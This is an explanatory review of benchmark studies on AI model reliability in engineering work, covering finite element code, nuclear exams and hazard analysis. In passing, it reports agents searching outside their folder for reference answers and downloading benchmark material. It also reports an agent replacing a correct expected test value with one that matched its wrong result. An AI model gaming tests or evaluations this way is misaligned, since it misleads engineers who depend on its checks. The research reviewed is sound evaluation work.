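Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the broadest attempt to measure reliability. They define twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What they measured | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, actions, order of actions, and use of time and money across runs | Outcomes varied; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
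| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changes of data format and reworded requests | Faults and formats did little harm; the effect of rewording varied widely between models |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it is right | The match improved; telling right from wrong improved on only one benchmark |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how seriously | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

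The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The five runs of each task used a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, agents handle airline customers' requests. The team used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

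Reliability improved slightly overall, mostly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

The overall score may understate progress because it averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness had little room to improve, with scores on the tracker from 0.84 to 0.99. Outcome consistency had more room, with scores from 0.55 to 0.87, but it didn't reliably improve in newer models either. The main finding therefore doesn't depend only on how the team averaged its measures.

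The team had to correct its first formula for outcome consistency. Princeton's *Methodology* gives the original version, which divided the variance of the runs by *p*(1 − *p*) and subtracted the result from 1. It used the sample variance, which divides by the number of runs minus one, so with five runs the ratio was always 1.25 unless all the runs agreed. The formula then gave 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to zero. Tasks with four successes in five runs and tasks with three therefore both scored zero. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04, respectively. Four readers spotted the mistake independently, and scores from the first version aren't comparable with the current ones.

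The final version also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the benchmark and a file in a folder they could open. According to Princeton, the general trend held after these changes and with newer models added.

The study's methods are more useful for engineering than its numbers, since neither benchmark is about engineering. The team used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different one might change the results considerably. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The researchers caution that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy.

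### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much answers depend on wording. They reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and gave them to 13 models. They discarded rewordings that were too close to the original, then used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. They also turned off random sampling.

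Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but individual answers changed much more. On one factual benchmark, a small Qwen model got the same total score from the original questions as from a majority vote across the rewordings, yet the two disagreed on 23% of the questions. Answers that became wrong had cancelled out answers that became right. GPT-4.1 did much better. It answered 94% of the school maths problems correctly in their original wording, but for 15% of them it was right in some wordings and wrong in others. When Faghih and colleagues also counted different wrong numbers as different answers, they found more variation than with right-or-wrong marking alone.

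Some of these changes may come from rewordings that altered the question's meaning. People who checked about 1,250 pairs judged the two questions equivalent in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The researchers report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged. The models tested are mostly from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones were more stable, so current models probably do better.

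The results also show a weakness in how Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect of rewording. They divide the accuracy on reworded requests by the accuracy on the originals, so answers that change from right to wrong cancel out those that change from wrong to right. An engineering test should compare answers task by task. For the pressure vessel, it could give a radius of 500 mm in one version and a diameter of 1 m in another, or list the pressure last instead of first. The correct stress is 100 MPa in every version.

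### More runs or more tasks

An average score is uncertain partly because the model varies between runs and partly because the tasks are only a sample of those it will meet. More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the model. For *N* tasks with *R* runs each, the variance of the average score is

(σ² + *w* / *R*) / *N*

where σ² is the variance between the tasks' true success rates, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance between runs of the same task. The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ² / (σ² + *w*), is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, σ² is 0.16, *w* is 0.09 and ρ is 0.64.

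A high ρ means that another run of the same task adds little new information. Survey statisticians have long faced this problem, because people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these statisticians correct for it with the design effect, 1 + (*R* − 1)ρ, which is the ratio of the variance to what it would be if every observation were independent.

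Suppose ρ is 0.75 and a team runs 100 tasks five times each. The design effect is 4, so the 500 runs give as much information about new tasks as 125 independent runs would. Ten runs per task would raise that to 129, and further repeats could never raise it above 133, which is 100 divided by ρ. Running 200 different tasks once each would give more information and take much less computing.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and found a median correlation (ρ) of 0.744 between runs on the same problem. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Compared with a single run, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Treating every run as independent made the intervals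 about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, the test couldn't distinguish between the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking.

More runs still help in some situations. If a firm uses a model only for the same 40 standard calculations, those are the full set of tasks rather than a sample, so every extra run makes the result more precise. Runs can also vary more than tasks do, as *EVA-Bench* (2026) found on all nine of its measures for voice agents. And new tasks may be expensive. Zhou and colleagues estimate that five runs per task is the best use of a budget when a new problem with a checked answer costs about 73 times as much as one run. An engineering problem could easily cost more if an expert needs hours to produce the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues' results come from one benchmark at one temperature, so they recommend starting with two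 or three runs per task to estimate ρ.

A tool can have a high intraclass correlation (ρ) without being dependable. In the tests by Momeni and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a ρ of 0.93 but a low average score. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that ρ depends on the range of difficulty in the tasks as well as on the agent's consistency. Adding some very easy and very hard tasks would raise ρ without making the agent any more consistent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calls ρ the reliability of a single run. In statistics, reliability means how well a score separates the things under comparison, not the probability that the tool works.

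### Time horizons and engineering requirements

METR's time horizon is also based on a success rate. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, estimated by fitting a curve to results on tasks of different lengths. Fifty per cent is a reasonable point for tracking progress, because the curve is steepest there and the point is easiest to locate. But if a model has a 50% chance on each attempt at a task of that length, its chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts (Pass^5) is only 3%. The horizon also doesn't distinguish a model that always solves the same half of the tasks (an outcome consistency of 1) from one that solves every task half the time (an outcome consistency of 0).

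Requiring a higher success rate can greatly shorten the horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of ten hours at 50% success and two hours at 80%. If the same S-shaped (logistic) curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about three minutes. The real figure could be quite different, since rare failures on short tasks, such as misreading a unit, may have little to do with task length.

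Engineering limits can be far stricter than a 99% success rate. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A model that helps with one calculation doesn't have to meet such a target alone, because other people and systems check the work. Engineers would still need to decide what success rate their use requires, then find the longest tasks on which the model achieves it.

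## Measured error rates in simulation code, calculation and hazard analysis

Researchers need realistic tasks and trusted answers to measure how often models are wrong in technical work. Simulation code is one of the few areas that have both. Hazard analysis has many realistic tasks but no complete set of answers, so its published error rates are harder to interpret.

### Finite element code

Finite element analysis predicts how a structure will bend, stretch or vibrate by dividing it into small pieces, called elements, then working out the equations of mechanics for each piece and combining them. Hamdi and colleagues gave language models 17 finite element programming tasks. Some were short, such as updating the stress in a metal bar that has begun to deform permanently. Others required a complete analysis, such as simulating the vibration of a three-dimensional body. For each task, the model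 received the name and inputs of a Python function and a long description of what to compute, including the order of the results. Fifteen models attempted each task five times, for 85 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the function agreed with a reference program on every test input.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate without running its code, at 87.1%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both reached 82.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last with 32.9%. The order of the top models is uncertain because Fable's score has a standard error of about seven percentage points if the 17 tasks are treated as a random sample. The tasks also cover only 11 distinct problems, since several are versions of one problem with different amounts of ready-made code.

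Fable was right every time on 13 of the 17 tasks and failed 11 times on the other four. Eight of those failures involved the Specht element, a triangular element for thin plates. The formulas that describe how this element deforms, called shape functions, are evidently hard for models to derive, as the 15 models got them right in only four of 75 attempts. Fable wrote correct plate-bending code in all five runs when the researchers supplied the formulas, and in none of the five when they didn't. An engineer could therefore take the formulas from a trusted library and have the model write the rest of the code.

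In a separate trial, the models wrote tests instead of code. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected versions known to be faulty.

| Model | Correct code | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

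Being good at writing code did not make a model good at testing it. Fable's tests for plate bending never succeeded, even though its plate-bending code was always right when it was given the shape functions. Astra never derived the Specht shape functions correctly, but its tests for them always succeeded, probably because a test can check known properties of the functions without deriving their formulas. The test scores cover only the faulty programs that the researchers chose, so they don't show how well a model would find its own mistakes.

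### When models can run their code

Six of the models also worked as agents, using two scaffolds. SimpleAgent let them run Python and submit a program. OpenHands also let them edit files, use a command line and browse the web.

With SimpleAgent, which gave it the means to test its work, Claude Opus 5's chance of at least one success in three runs (Pass@3) rose from 90.6% to 96.5%. Its chance of succeeding in all three (Pass^3) rose from 65.9% to 77.1%, so at least one of three runs would still produce a wrong or missing program about 23% of the time. The 96.5% Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is correct.

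The gain varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate doubled to 65.9% with SimpleAgent, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose only from 54.1% to 57.6%. On one vibration task, Luna succeeded in all five runs without tools and in none with OpenHands, although it submitted a finished program each time.

In 83 of 510 runs, the OpenHands agent reached its token or time limit and submitted nothing, compared with nine of 510 for SimpleAgent. These failures were less dangerous than wrong programs because an engineer can more easily notice that a program is missing than that it is wrong. Across both scaffolds, the agents submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. For Opus 5, the strongest of the six models, about 12% were wrong.

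The OpenHands scores may also be slightly too high. In early runs, some agents tried to find the reference programs outside their folder, so Hamdi and colleagues isolated the agents from those files. But the agents still had internet access, and some downloaded material from the public site of an earlier version of the benchmark.

### How agents approved their own wrong code

All 249 wrong programs came from agents that had done some checking before they submitted. Hamdi and colleagues examined the record of each run and sorted the checking failures into six kinds, several of which could occur in the same run.

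| What went wrong | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a program because its equations were symmetric and it handled rigid movement properly |
| Code and tests shared a mistake | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material property and used the same misreading to calculate the expected answers |
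| The agent changed a test to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong result |
| The agent changed the code after testing | 6.0% | Luna's last edit produced a negative total for permanent deformation, which is physically impossible |
| The tests allowed too much error | 4.4% | Luna's tolerance was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

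In 55% of the cases, the tests both covered too few situations and checked only general properties. General checks are weak because a wrong formula can pass them. For the pressure vessel, an agent might confirm that doubling the pressure doubles the stress, but this is true of both the correct formula and the lengthwise formula. A calculation with known numbers would distinguish them, as long as the expected answer didn't come from the agent's own formula.

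The percentages are less exact than they look because three language models classified each of the 249 cases and agreed completely on only 104. GPT-6 Astra decided the rest. The study also covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents tested just as poorly but still got the right result. If weak testing is equally common in successful runs, it may not predict which programs are wrong.

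### Giving the tests to a second agent

Hamdi and colleagues then separated the two jobs, with GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it. The tester could run the program but not read its source, so it had to base its tests on the task description. It reran its existing tests on every new version, sent the coder written feedback and decided when to submit.

This pair got 79 of 85 runs right. Its Pass^3 of 88.8% and Pass@3 of 97.6% were the highest in the study. The 85 runs cost about $66 in total. With the roles reversed, the pair got 75 runs right and its Pass^3 was 84.7%.

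A task about a rubber-like material shows how the tester helped. Fable, the coder, wrote a first version that matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and shapes, and the code failed seven of 15 tests. Fable corrected part of the calculation, which reduced the failures to four. Astra then shifted the body's whole boundary by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved by that amount, but one moved by a different amount, and Fable traced the fault to an incorrect derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the researchers' own evaluation.

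It is unclear how much of the improvement came from having a second agent and how much from running the code, because neither Astra nor Fable worked alone with tools. On the hardest version of the plate problem, Astra succeeded in three of five runs both with and without a tester, and Fable failed all five either way. Across the two arrangements, the tester approved all 16 wrong programs.

The study covers one branch of engineering, with five runs per task. The tasks are harder than introductory finite element problems, so models may make fewer errors in routine work. But an engineer's request would rarely be as detailed as the descriptions the models received, which may make errors more common in practice.

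### Nuclear engineering questions

In *NuclearQAv2*, Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 1,239 questions based on a nuclear engineering textbook, three times each. On the 206 calculation questions, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored highest, at 79%, and GPT-5.4 scored 72%. GPT-5.2 scored highest on true-or-false questions (80%) and on questions with short written answers (82%).

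The researchers used a lenient tolerance for calculations, accepting any number within 15% of the reference answer. An answer of 86 MPa would therefore pass for a pressure vessel whose true stress is 100 MPa. If the steel could carry only 90 MPa, an engineer who relied on that answer would approve an unsafe vessel.

In other respects, the test may make models look worse than they are. One sample question asks how many kilograms of natural uranium a plant needs to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and the model must answer with a number and no reasoning. The reference answer is 200. But the amount depends on how far the plant enriches the fuel and how much uranium-235 it leaves in the waste, and the question gives neither. For fuel enriched to 3%, the plant needs about 199 kg if the waste contains 0.25% uranium-235 but about 158 kg if it contains 0.1%, and an answer of 158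 would be marked wrong. In real work, the best response would be to ask for the missing figures, but this format gives no credit for that.

The true-or-false scores also look odd, because three OpenAI models and one from NVIDIA all scored between 79% and 80% even though their calculation scores ranged from 67% to 79%. Some of the reference answers may be wrong or ambiguous. Llama 3 70B, an older model, generated some of the questions, although people screened them afterwards.

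A textbook test like this shows whether a model knows a field's standard facts and methods. A model that scores 79% could have an error rate other than 21% on calculations at a nuclear plant, because the plant's questions would be different, the engineer could supply the data, and the model could use a calculator or write a program.

### The reactor operator exam

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested models on 14 engineering fundamentals exams from 2015 to 2021. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave these exams to trainee reactor operators until 2021. Each exam had 50 multiple-choice questions, and the official pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up.

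Nuclear plants often can't send their data to outside servers, so the test used Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that can run on a single workstation. It answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the 14 exam papers. After further training on 3,577 practice questions with worked explanations, and with access to government handbooks, it answered 79.8% correctly and passed eight papers. This result shows what a plant could run privately, but a leading commercial model might do considerably better.

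The extra training helped more on some exams than on others. On the 2015 exam for boiling water reactors, the improved model scored 68%, about 11 points below its average for that reactor type, while the original model was less than four points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues think the practice questions covered some of that exam's topics poorly. A plant that relied on the model's average score would not know about such a gap.

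Without the handbooks, training raised the model's accuracy on text-only questions from 47% to 78%, but its accuracy on questions with diagrams fell from 71% to 65%. That fall amounts to only eight questions and may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason to retest each kind of work separately after changing a model.

Human candidates had the same pass mark, but they also had to pass a written exam on their own plant and a practical operating test. The fundamentals exam did not cover plant-specific rules or emergency procedures, where a wrong answer could be most dangerous. The model's result is therefore close to the minimum standard for one part of an operator's knowledge, and is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a control room.

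### How engineers look for hazards

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. Each combination that makes sense is a deviation from normal operation. The team records its possible causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards, then recommends any changes. For a reactor's cooling water, the cause of "no flow" might be a failed pump, the consequence an overheated reactor and the safeguard a temperature alarm. If the alarm would leave operators too little time to respond, the team might recommend an automatic shutdown.

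According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a company's specialists in work methods devised HAZOP for its engineers because the quality of earlier reviews depended too heavily on who was in the team. The chemical industry began to use it widely after the 1974 Flixborough disaster, an explosion at a British chemical plant that killed 28 people. The guide words make a team's search more systematic but not necessarily complete. Elhosary (2024) notes that a team can overlook hazards that don't relate to any guide word, and that the method covers single events rather than combinations.

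System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that can happen even when no part breaks. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* explains, most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. The analyst works through four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them.
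2. Draw a diagram of what controls what.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out what could cause each of them.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For example, a car's automatic brake might stay off when the car ahead stops, come on when the road is clear, come on too late, or release before the car has stopped. All four can happen without a fault in the brake. A sensor that works as specified might fail to recognise a lorry parked across the road.

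### Scoring hazard studies without a complete answer key

Researchers usually score a hazard study against a reference list drawn up by experts. Recall is the share of the reference hazards that the model found, and precision is the share of the hazards it listed that are valid. If the experts list 40 hazards and the model lists 60, of which 30 match, the model's recall is 75% and its precision is 50%.

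But the experts may have missed some hazards. If ten of the model's 30 unmatched hazards turn out to be real, there are at least 50 real hazards, of which the model found 40. Its recall rises to 80% and its precision to 67%. The experts also found 40 of the 50, so their recall is 80% too. The original scores were wrong only because the reference list was incomplete.

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that no reference list can fully settle such questions. Severity depends on the setting, so an unexpected robot-arm movement may be a minor problem in a supervised factory but a critical one in the home of someone with dementia. Nobody can confirm before an accident that a list is complete. Experts also disagree for good reasons, and Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different diagrams of how the same system could fail.

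This is a strong argument against giving a whole hazard study a single accuracy score, but narrower tests are still possible. If a similar plant once exploded because its cooling water stopped, a study that omits that scenario has a serious gap, whatever experts think of the rest. Researchers can also ask narrower questions. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* uses 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, and concludes that the models it tested were far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

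Experts can also judge the output directly, as Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) did in *AI-assisted HAZOP* for a portable drinking-water system. This lets experts identify invalid rows, but they can notice missing ones only if they think of the hazards themselves.

Improving recall can also reduce precision. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes an automated form of STPA in which a model extracts the items for the analysis through several queries. Precision fell steadily as the researchers added queries, so they used further queries to check the items and remove false ones. In safety work, a false hazard is usually better than a missed one because an engineer can cross it out. But a list with hundreds of false hazards takes a long time to review and may hide the few that matter.

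### Error rates in hazard analysis

Early studies found that models were useful but unreliable. In Diemert and Weber's *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), ChatGPT helped with an STPA of a water heater. Two analysts judged its answers, and Siddique reports that 64% contained useful information. Qi, Zhao and colleagues tried ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). They concluded that it might be inadequate without human intervention but could outperform human experts if people designed the process carefully.

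Some early mistakes were in applying the method itself. In the workshop slides *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT never produced a satellite hazard that met the definition in the STPA handbook. One of its answers was that the onboard processor fails to carry out commands correctly. That is a component fault, whereas a hazard in STPA is a dangerous state of the whole system, such as a satellite on a collision course. An analysis that starts from component faults is likely to miss accidents in which no component fails, and finding those is the main reason for using STPA.

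Siddique also cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 identified. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in STPA analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini, though ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. They compared the resulting hazard and operability (HAZOP) worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet (F1), but only 19–37% of their accident scenarios were valid.

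Using the same vocabulary as the experts probably raised the models' similarity scores. A worksheet row can mention the right pump, valve and alarm but still list a consequence that the stated cause could not produce. Gemini generated the most scenarios, averaging 34 per worksheet, but even at the highest validity rate in the study, only about 13 of them would have been valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. Engineers generally prefer physical protection, such as a relief valve, where practical, because procedures depend on people following them under stress.

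These figures are probably too pessimistic for the best current models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and models have improved greatly at other technical work. The more recent studies provide better evidence about speed and volume than about correctness. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report that their system produces about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. They evaluated it by comparing workflows and consulting experts, because few industrial HAZOP studies are available as reference answers. If an expert needed three minutes to check each row, checking all 200 would take ten hours.

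The number of hazards listed also depends heavily on the model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, five models used the same STPA software on a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45. When the researchers repeated the work with four of the models, the totals for each model and system usually varied by 12% or less, so a model can be fairly consistent and still list a quarter as many as another. Without a reference list, it's impossible to tell whether GPT-4o missed important hazards or Claude listed unnecessary ones.

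The software prevented one kind of omission. For every control action, it created a blank entry for each of the four ways the action could be unsafe, and the model had to fill in the entry or explain why it didn't apply. But the model drew up the list of controllers and their actions. If the model left out a controller, the software would create no entries for that controller, and the finished table would still look complete.

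The same study provides weak evidence that newer models find more safeguards. The researchers had models analyse the STPA software itself and searched the results for eight safeguards, such as logging every request to a model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. However, the older pair covered six when its instructions left out the safety principles. The search also relied on matching words, so the difference may be due more to phrasing than to hazard analysis.

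### Applying a benchmark score to real work

Benchmark scores usually don't reflect how severe an error is. In a hazard study, leaving out a small water leak lowers recall as much as leaving out an explosion. Researchers could weight hazards by severity, but experts disagree about the weights too.

The score also depends on how many unusual cases the test contains. Suppose a model gets 99% of routine calculations right but only 60% of unusual ones, and 20 of every 1,000 calculations in an office are unusual. In those 1,000 calculations, it would make about ten errors on routine cases and eight on unusual ones, so 2% of the work would account for about 45% of the errors. A benchmark with only routine cases would show a 1% error rate and miss the 40% error rate on unusual ones.

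In the finite element tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's program was correct for a perfect cube but wrong for distorted shapes, so it would have passed a benchmark that used only cubes. Real components are rarely perfect cubes, so an engineer would probably have encountered the error quickly but might not have recognised it.

Incomplete instructions cause errors that most benchmarks can't measure. Hamdi and colleagues specified the loads, the material behaviour and how the structure was supported, all of which an engineer often has to decide. Engineers also leave out facts that seem obvious, such as a vessel's location outdoors in a cold climate, where some steels become brittle. A fairer test would leave essential facts out of some requests and give credit for clarifying questions.

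### How often people make the same mistakes

Few studies compare models with people doing the same work. Hamdi and colleagues didn't give their tasks to engineers, so the 87.1% figure could be better or worse than an engineer's first attempt. A fair comparison would also have to let both the models and the engineers run their code, since few engineers would submit a program without trying it. The 80% pass mark in the reactor exam is the closest figure here to a human benchmark, but it is the minimum score for one exam, not a measure of how often licensed operators make mistakes.

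*HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI*, a presentation hosted by Purdue University, notes that human teams often overlook important scenarios in hazard studies and that US accident investigators routinely identify poor hazard analysis as a root cause of accidents. It gives no error rate, and accident investigations can't provide one because they examine the studies that failed, not the many that may have prevented accidents.

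Two independent teams could provide a rough estimate of the total number of hazards without a complete answer key. Suppose each team lists 40 valid hazards for the same plant, and 32 appear on both lists. The second team therefore found 80% of the first team's hazards. If the teams' omissions are unrelated, the second team probably found about 80% of all the hazards, which suggests a total of 40 / 0.8, or 50. A model that analysed the same plant separately could be scored in the same way. The method would overstate the share of hazards found if the analyses tended to miss the same ones, which is likely when they all use the same guide words.

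## Agreement, stated confidence and second models as warning signs

An engineer who gives a model a new problem has no reference answer to compare the result with. Three easy-to-obtain signals can still suggest which results to check first.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Several answers to one question from the same model | The most common answer and its share of the runs | Errors the model repeats in every run |
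| Stated confidence | One answer and a request for the chance that it is right | A percentage | Errors with a high percentage |
| Second model | The question, usually with the first model's answer | A verdict, or a second answer to compare | Errors both models make |

### Majority voting

The simplest way to use agreement is to take the most common answer. Suppose three runs are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong when two or three runs are wrong, which happens in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases.

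Suppose all three runs fail together in 5% of cases, while each is still wrong 10% of the time overall. Each run is therefore wrong in about 5.3% of the remaining cases, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10. The majority is wrong in about 0.8% of those cases, so its total error rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%, which is about twice the rate for unrelated mistakes.

The effect on unanimous answers is much larger. About one unanimous answer in 730 would be wrong if mistakes were unrelated, compared with about one in 17 with the shared failures. These figures assume that wrong answers always match. When they differ, there may be no majority, which is a useful warning.

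### Semantic entropy

For written answers, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured agreement by grouping answers by meaning. Their method samples about ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller classifier. It then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. In its simplest form, the semantic entropy is

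−Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If ten runs all give the pressure vessel's stress as 100 MPa, the entropy is 0. If eight give 100 and two give 50, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. For a long document, the method splits the text into separate claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions.

Researchers usually score such signals by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In tests on models that are now old, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning.

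The grouping can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, and the method treated this harmless difference as uncertainty. The opposite mistake, grouping answers that disagree, is more dangerous. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that a judge may be more likely to merge answers whose meanings are close. If it put "valve fails open" and "valve fails closed" in one group, the method would miss a real disagreement about a hazard.

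### The error repeated every time

Semantic entropy is zero whenever every run gives the same answer, right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help with systematic errors, such as a misconception the model learned in training. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by sampling 15 further answers to each question a model had got wrong. For a small Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, at detecting errors the model repeated every time. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more.

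Repeated errors can make up nearly all of a model's mistakes. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if it appeared at least nine times. At a low temperature, Llama 3.3 70B was consistently wrong on 18% of questions and inconsistently wrong on 1%. Disagreement between runs would have revealed about one in 19 of its errors.

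Disagreement was a more useful warning at a higher temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model increased the share of its errors that came with disagreement from about 12% to 41%. Accuracy hardly changed, and the share of questions an engineer would have to check rose from 4% to 13%. A team that lowers the temperature to get tidier output may therefore lose a warning it could have had with little extra effort.

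Reasoning before answering also makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match across runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models eight times per problem with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers matched was higher in all ten comparisons, rising, for example, from 30% to 49% for the larger model on one set of maths problems. Reasoning also reduced errors, so majority voting still captured about the same share of the possible improvement on those problems.

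In long documents, one invented fact can lead to others that fit it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that in small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the follow-on inventions than on the first. In a hazard study, the rows that build on a false assumption might therefore look more certain than the row that introduced it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Asking a model how likely its answer is to be right takes almost no effort, but its stated confidence can be good or bad on two separate measures, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that answers given 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones.

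Suppose two imaginary tools each get 20 of 100 calculations wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 20.

| Tool | Stated confidence | Calculations | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 100 | 20 |
| E | 99% | 80 | 4 |
| E | 90% | 20 | 16 |

Tool D is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help the reviewer choose which calculations to check. Checking 20 at random would find about four errors. Tool E is badly overconfident, yet checking its 20 lowest-rated calculations would find 16 errors. The AUROC is 0.5 for D and about 0.88 for E.

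Calibration still matters when an engineer is deciding whether to check a tool's output at all. An engineer who believed Tool E's stated confidence of 90% might approve those 20 calculations without reading them, and 16 of them would be wrong.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair. A developer can use a set of known answers to rescale a model's confidence figures until their average matches its accuracy, but this does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1's token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97% on decisions that were right only 53% of the time. Rescaling brought the average down to 53%, but the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, stayed at about 0.62–0.64.

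Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimated how many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce errors when its confidence scores only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones. They report that AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 was wrong 25% of the time. To cut the errors among accepted answers to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If an engineering team sent the withheld answers to a reviewer, the reviewer would have to check about 62 of every 100 results. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would still withhold about 28% of its correct answers for the same 5% target.

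### How good stated confidence is

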